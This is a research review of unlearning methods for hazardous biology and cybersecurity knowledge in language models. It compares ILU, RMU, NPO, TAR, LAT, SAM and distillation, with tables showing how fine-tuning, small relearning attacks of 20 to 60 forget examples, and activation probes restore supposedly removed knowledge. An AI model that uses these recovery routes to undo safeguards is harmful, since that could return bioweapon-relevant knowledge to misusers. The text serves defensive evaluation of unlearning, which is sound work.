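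Those Qwen results are for NPO without the penalty. On Zephyr, NPO with ILU reached 40% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on it, about the same as the original model after the same training. Fine-tuning can therefore bring back the ability to write mathematical solutions, but the samples show that the ability to answer biology questions may not recover. This kind of damage is not unique to ILU. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) describes a search for harmless questions that unlearned models can no longer answer. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of the test questions, which the original model could answer. A search for failures finds more of them than ordinary use would, but standard benchmarks had missed these.

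High forget quality in an ILU model can therefore mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model breaks down whenever the subject comes up. The second may be acceptable to a developer worried about bioweapons, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed, and other training may be able to repair the breakdown.

### A test of the released models

A researcher outside the group has since fine-tuned several published Llama-3-8B-Instruct models on GSM8K and measured their accuracy on the biology part of WMDP. The untouched model scores 73.2%. The last column gives the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

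| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% |

ILU helped in both cases, but much less than on Zephyr, where GSM8K training recovered an average of about 84% of the gap with RMU alone and only an eighth with ILU. The result for plain RMU thus roughly agrees with the paper, but the result for ILU is far worse.

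The paper averages recovery over the fine-tuning run, while the outside test measures it only at the end, but this cannot account for the difference. Even if all the recovery on Zephyr had come at the last of the three measurement points, the final recovery would be three times the average, or about 12 of the 32 points that RMU with ILU had removed, which is still well below 61%. A different base model or harsher training settings could explain the difference. If the released ILU models used the default penalty on GSM8K, as Fan and colleagues did for their NPO version, the outside test should have been among the easiest for them.

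The comparison has its own weak points. It covers only one fine-tuning dataset. The plain RMU model came from a different developer, Scale AI, so it may differ from the ILU version in more than the penalty. It had also forgotten about six points more at the start. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt, so a rise in their scores may reflect a change in which of the four answer letters they pick rather than recovered knowledge. The RMU model with ILU was less damaged and could still refuse harmful requests normally, so its 61% is the most informative result for ILU.

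The amount of removed knowledge that returns under plain RMU also varies between experiments. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned Qwen model for 250 steps on GSM8K, MNLI or SST-2, and the RMU version's WMDP score went from 32% to between 32% and 36%, so ILU would have had almost no recovery to prevent. They also report that the penalty made NPO on Llama-3 more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, which is the same direction of effect as in the outside test.

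The same outside researcher also recovered knowledge from the RMU model with ILU without fine-tuning it, using a separate probe of its internal activations. In a small sample of the newly correct answers, the model's explanation supported the answer only 47% of the time, and an even smaller check after fine-tuning suggested much the same. The accuracy figures therefore probably overstate how much usable knowledge came back, but some of it evidently was still there. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, similarly conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

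## How does ILU compare with tamper-resistance methods?

A tamper-resistant model keeps its safeguards even when someone retrains it to remove them. Wang and colleagues compared ILU with three methods designed for this or a similar purpose: tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR), latent adversarial training (LAT) and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Each disturbs the model during unlearning and trains it so that the unlearning holds despite the disturbance.

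### Disturbing the model on purpose

TAR disturbs the model by attacking it. In an inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model to recover the removed knowledge, which changes the weights by some amount $\Delta$. An outer loop then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have failed. In simplified form, TAR minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\left[\ell_f(\theta+\Delta)\right]+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

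where the average runs over many simulated attacks. TAR is slow because it has to run these attacks throughout training. They can't be very short either, since an attacker who keeps going can undo a defense that only counters the early steps.

The retain loss in this formula uses $\theta$, not $\theta+\Delta$. TAR therefore checks whether the model still has its old abilities but not whether it can still learn new ones, as Li and colleagues point out in *Not All Change Is Damage*. A model that kept its old abilities but had become hard to train on anything would pass this check.

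LAT disturbs the model's activations instead of its weights. While the model processes forget data, an adversary adds a small vector to the activations, chosen to revive the unwanted behavior as much as possible. LAT then trains the model to suppress the behavior despite this vector. This is meant to make the forgetting also survive the disturbances that fine-tuning causes.

SAM goes back to the weights but replaces the simulated attack with a single small shift $\delta$ in the worst direction:

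$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\gamma\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

To a first approximation, the worst weight shift of length $\rho$ raises the forget loss by $\rho\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$, so SAM favors weights around which the forget loss is flat. The argument for durability is more direct for SAM than for ILU. The harm from a small fine-tuning step on a dataset $D$ depends on the inner product of $\nabla\ell_f$ and $\nabla\ell_D$, whose magnitude is at most the product of their lengths. If $\lVert\nabla\ell_f\rVert$ is small, one such step on any dataset does little harm. ILU's penalty does not give this bound. But the argument for SAM weakens as fine-tuning moves the weights further, because a single small shift does not represent the accumulated effect of many steps.

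### Six harmless tasks

Wang and colleagues compared ILU with LAT and TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using NPO as the underlying unlearning method and the same six unrelated tasks as on Zephyr. RA and FA are again averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Forget quality before fine-tuning | RA | MMLU before fine-tuning | FA | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 62.40 | 75.02 | – |
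| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 56.84 | 85.54 | 15.3 |
| LAT | 0.72 | 0.64 | 57.84 | 85.38 | 21.2 |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 58.56 | 86.15 | 7,441.9 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 57.68 | 85.81 | 118.2 |

Before fine-tuning, all four unlearned models had almost none of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Fine-tuning then lowered forget quality by an average of 12 points for NPO, 8 for LAT, 3 for ILU and 2 for TAR. TAR and ILU have the same RA, even before rounding. ILU did better after fine-tuning on GSM8K and WinoGrande, TAR did better after fine-tuning on AGNews, MNLI and QQP, and they tied on SST-2, with no difference larger than two points.

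TAR took about five days to train, roughly 63 times as long as ILU, which took two hours. ILU took about eight times as long as plain NPO. For a company that releases one large model a year, five days of training may be acceptable. The difference matters more to anyone who has to try many settings before finding one that works, which is common in unlearning.

TAR has a small lead in MMLU and fine-tuning accuracy. These results therefore don't support the worry that TAR might make a model hard to train, at least for these six tasks.

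The original model's FA of 75.02 is almost certainly wrong. The paper lists its GSM8K accuracy as 0.75, while every other accuracy in that comparison is a percentage. If the entry should be 75%, the average rises to 87.4, above all four unlearned models. The printed average makes unlearning appear to improve later learning by ten points, when unlearning probably made it slightly worse. After training on GSM8K, the unlearned models solve only 55% to 57% of the problems, compared with 75% for the original if the correction is right. All four share this large loss, so the likely cause is NPO, not any of the defenses added to it.

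### Sixty examples from the forget set

For the deliberate threat, Wang and colleagues went back to Zephyr and fine-tuned the unlearned models on 60 examples drawn at random from the forget set. The table gives forget quality on WMDP:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
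| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The original Zephyr has a forget quality of 0.36, so sixty examples were enough to undo RMU completely and NPO almost completely. With ILU, the attack restored 44% of what RMU had removed, compared with 20% with SAM. ILU gives some protection against this attack even though its penalty uses only school mathematics problems, but SAM is clearly better.

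Wang and colleagues reply that SAM optimizes sharpness explicitly "with prior knowledge of the attack space", whereas ILU becomes robust as a by-product of training for something else. That fairly describes what each method is for, but SAM doesn't need to know the attacker's data. It uses the forget set, which any unlearning method already has, and guards against the most damaging small change to the model's weights. A developer who expects attackers would have no reason to prefer robustness that comes as a by-product. The ILU researchers did not make SAM look bad, and they had no obvious motive to, since three of them also helped adapt it to unlearning.

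This test doesn't include TAR or LAT, just as the six harmless tasks don't include SAM. TAR's absence matters most, because TAR is designed to resist deliberate tampering. ILU matched TAR against the accidental threat, which is easier and is the one ILU was made for, but the paper doesn't show that ILU would match TAR against an attacker.

TAR would have been an imperfect standard for comparison, because later evaluations found its protection less durable than the first results suggested. It held against some attacks but failed against others that differed only modestly from those used in its training. Any defense trained against particular attacks runs this risk. A proper comparison of ILU and TAR would need several kinds of attack, including some that neither method used in training.

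### ILU on invented authors

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) independently tested ILU against deliberate relearning. They used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model is fine-tuned on facts about invented authors and then has to unlearn some of them. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 20 forget examples and asked it about the rest of the forget set. The score measures how much its answers overlap with the correct ones, so lower is better. Plain NPO scored 0.348, NPO with ILU 0.343 and NPO with LAT 0.342.

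On this test, ILU added almost nothing to NPO. The result was similar when the attack could change all the weights instead of only a small added set (0.342 for NPO and 0.335 for ILU). These scores can't be compared with those from Zephyr, because the model, the knowledge and the measure are all different. But each experiment has its own NPO baseline, and ILU beat it clearly on Zephyr and barely here. Its benefit against deliberate relearning may therefore depend heavily on the setting.

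SAM scored worse, at 0.414, but it had also forgotten much less before the attack. Its average on four measures of remaining knowledge was then 0.762, while the other three were all close to 0.30. Its high score after the attack is therefore weak evidence about durability.

Yin and colleagues have an explanation for why additions like ILU don't solve the problem. For each token of a correct answer, they compute the margin

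$$m=\log p(\text{correct token})-\log p(\text{strongest rival})$$

and compare it with the margin of a model that never saw the forget data. They look at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. Across 14 unlearning methods and three model sizes, the unlearned model still favored the correct token more than the untaught model did in 41 of 42 cases. NPO gradually stops pushing once a text has become improbable, while the retain loss keeps pulling the other way because the retain and forget data share much of their wording. Training settles before the margin gets down to where it should be. ILU keeps NPO's forget loss, so it inherits this problem.

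Their remedy, margin calibration, adds a forget loss that keeps pushing the margin down until it is low enough. Added to ILU, it cut the score after relearning from 0.343 to 0.205. But over the whole panel, TOFU's measure of general usefulness fell from 0.27 to 0.11, and the margins usually went far below those of the untaught model. Such a model steers away from the right answers instead of merely being ignorant of the authors, and this leaves its own trace. Tests for whether a text was in the training data should score 0.5 if they do no better than chance. They averaged 0.106 for ILU with margin calibration, so reversing their verdicts would give a good detector.

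### Is SAM really better?

SAM's lead over ILU in the test with sixty examples comes from a single experiment, and SAM looks weaker in later work. Xiao and colleagues evaluated it with Deeb and Roger's stricter test, fine-tuning unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on four-fifths of the forget set and then asking the models about the remaining fifth. They also propose minor-component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions of the activations from the forget loss, so that unlearning has to act along the minor directions, which relearning seldom restores.

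The table shows accuracy after relearning, where random guessing would score 25%. Two of the base methods include CIR, which filters shared directions out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking is a forget loss that pushes the outputs of some layers away from their original values.

| Base method | Cyber: alone | Cyber: with SAM | Cyber: with MCU | Biology: alone | Biology: with SAM | Biology: with MCU |
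|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | – | 66.7 | 61.9 | – |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 49.8 | 49.0 | 48.7 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 |

Xiao and colleagues call SAM's benefit inconsistent, and the results support this, ranging from a gain of almost 15 points to a slight loss. The gain is about one point with plain RMU, even though SAM had worked very well with it on Zephyr. MCU's benefit varies less, but it beats SAM in only three of the six direct comparisons. In one of the other three, RMU with CIR on biology, SAM's advantage came with a six-point loss on MMLU.

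Neither addition does much for plain RMU. The largest improvement comes from CIR, which on its own cut the relearned biology score of MLP Breaking from 58.8% to 29.7%. With MCU added, relearning raised accuracy on the biology questions only from 22.8% to 26.4%, about what guessing would give. When the attacker trained the model to reproduce the original model's activations, an attack aimed directly at how MCU works, accuracy still reached only 28.0%. The experiments include neither ILU nor TAR, so we can't tell from them where either would rank.

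Li and colleagues also found that models unlearned with NPO recovered more of the forgotten knowledge when SAM was added. This happened in all four settings they tested, which covered two benchmarks and two models, after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget data. On TOFU, however, NPO, NPO with SAM and NPO with their own method each have four scores for remaining or recovered knowledge, and all twelve are exactly 0.68 points higher for the Qwen model than for the Llama model. Separate training runs on different models would not normally differ by a constant, so these TOFU scores need checking before anyone relies on them.

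The paper on update-matched unlearning cites ILU as a method that tests both durability and new learning, but gives no scores for it. Update-matched unlearning simulates attacks, as TAR does. The results for RMU and a simple gradient method are free of the constant difference. For the Llama model on TOFU, adding update-matched unlearning lowered the recovery score from 45 to 25 for the gradient method and from 88 to 52 for RMU. The improvement for RMU is large, but much of the knowledge is still recoverable.

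Update-matched unlearning is also evidence that rehearsing attacks need not take days. It treats the weight change from each simulated attack as fixed, which avoids computing how that change would differ if the model were slightly different. On a three-billion-parameter model, NPO took 0.55 GPU-hours with this method and 0.15 with SAM. If that holds for larger models, ILU's compute advantage over TAR may not extend to newer methods that rehearse attacks.

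### Unlearning again

A developer who keeps control of the weights has a simpler option, which is to repeat the unlearning when it fails. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called K-FADE. K-FADE takes a few large steps that make the forget data less probable, and it estimates how each weight change affects the retain data so that it can keep those effects small.

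They unlearned Zephyr with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, ELM, and then fine-tuned each model on one of three kinds of text: general encyclopedia articles, harmless biology papers or a small part of the forget set. None of the methods was robust, as fine-tuning restored nearly all of the biology score. For RMU and ELM, even the encyclopedia articles were enough. K-FADE resisted those articles best, but its unlearning did not survive fine-tuning on the biology papers.

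McKinney and colleagues then added the original unlearning change to the fine-tuned weights:

$$\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(\theta_{\text{unlearned}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

The part in brackets is the task vector of unlearning. Adding it takes almost no compute, and it lowered the biology score again even in models fine-tuned on the forget data. It worked much better for K-FADE than for the other two methods.

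A company that keeps its weights private therefore needs ILU less, since it can add the vector back after every fine-tuning run and test the result before anyone uses the model. Adding the vector back offers no protection once the weights are public.

### Copying the model into new weights

All the methods above start from weights that contain the unwanted knowledge and try to keep it from resurfacing. With distillation after unlearning, a developer instead applies ordinary unlearning to one model, then trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the first model's outputs on ordinary text. If the student starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit the weights where the suppressed knowledge may still be stored.

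The criterion for removal that Deeb and Roger proposed shows why this could work. Let $Y$ be the forgotten fact, $O$ the unlearned model's outputs on the training text and $\theta_s$ the student's weights. If the text itself doesn't reveal the fact, the student can learn about $Y$ only through $O$, and so

$$I(\theta_s;Y)\le I(O;Y)$$

Unlearning that only suppresses a fact is then enough, if the suppression is complete on the text used for copying. Any trace of the fact in the output probabilities could still pass to the student.

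In early experiments on fairly small models, students resisted relearning much better than the models they had copied. Copying seems to matter more than the form of the loss. Yin and colleagues tested two methods, UNDIAL and JensUn, that use distillation-style losses but start from the original weights. After relearning on 20 examples, models unlearned with these methods recovered more than those unlearned with plain NPO (0.381 and 0.447, against 0.348).

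The drawback is that training a capable student from random weights can take nearly as much compute as training the original model, and unlearning was supposed to avoid that much training. A compromise is to start from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but also more of the model's other knowledge and abilities, which the student then has to relearn.
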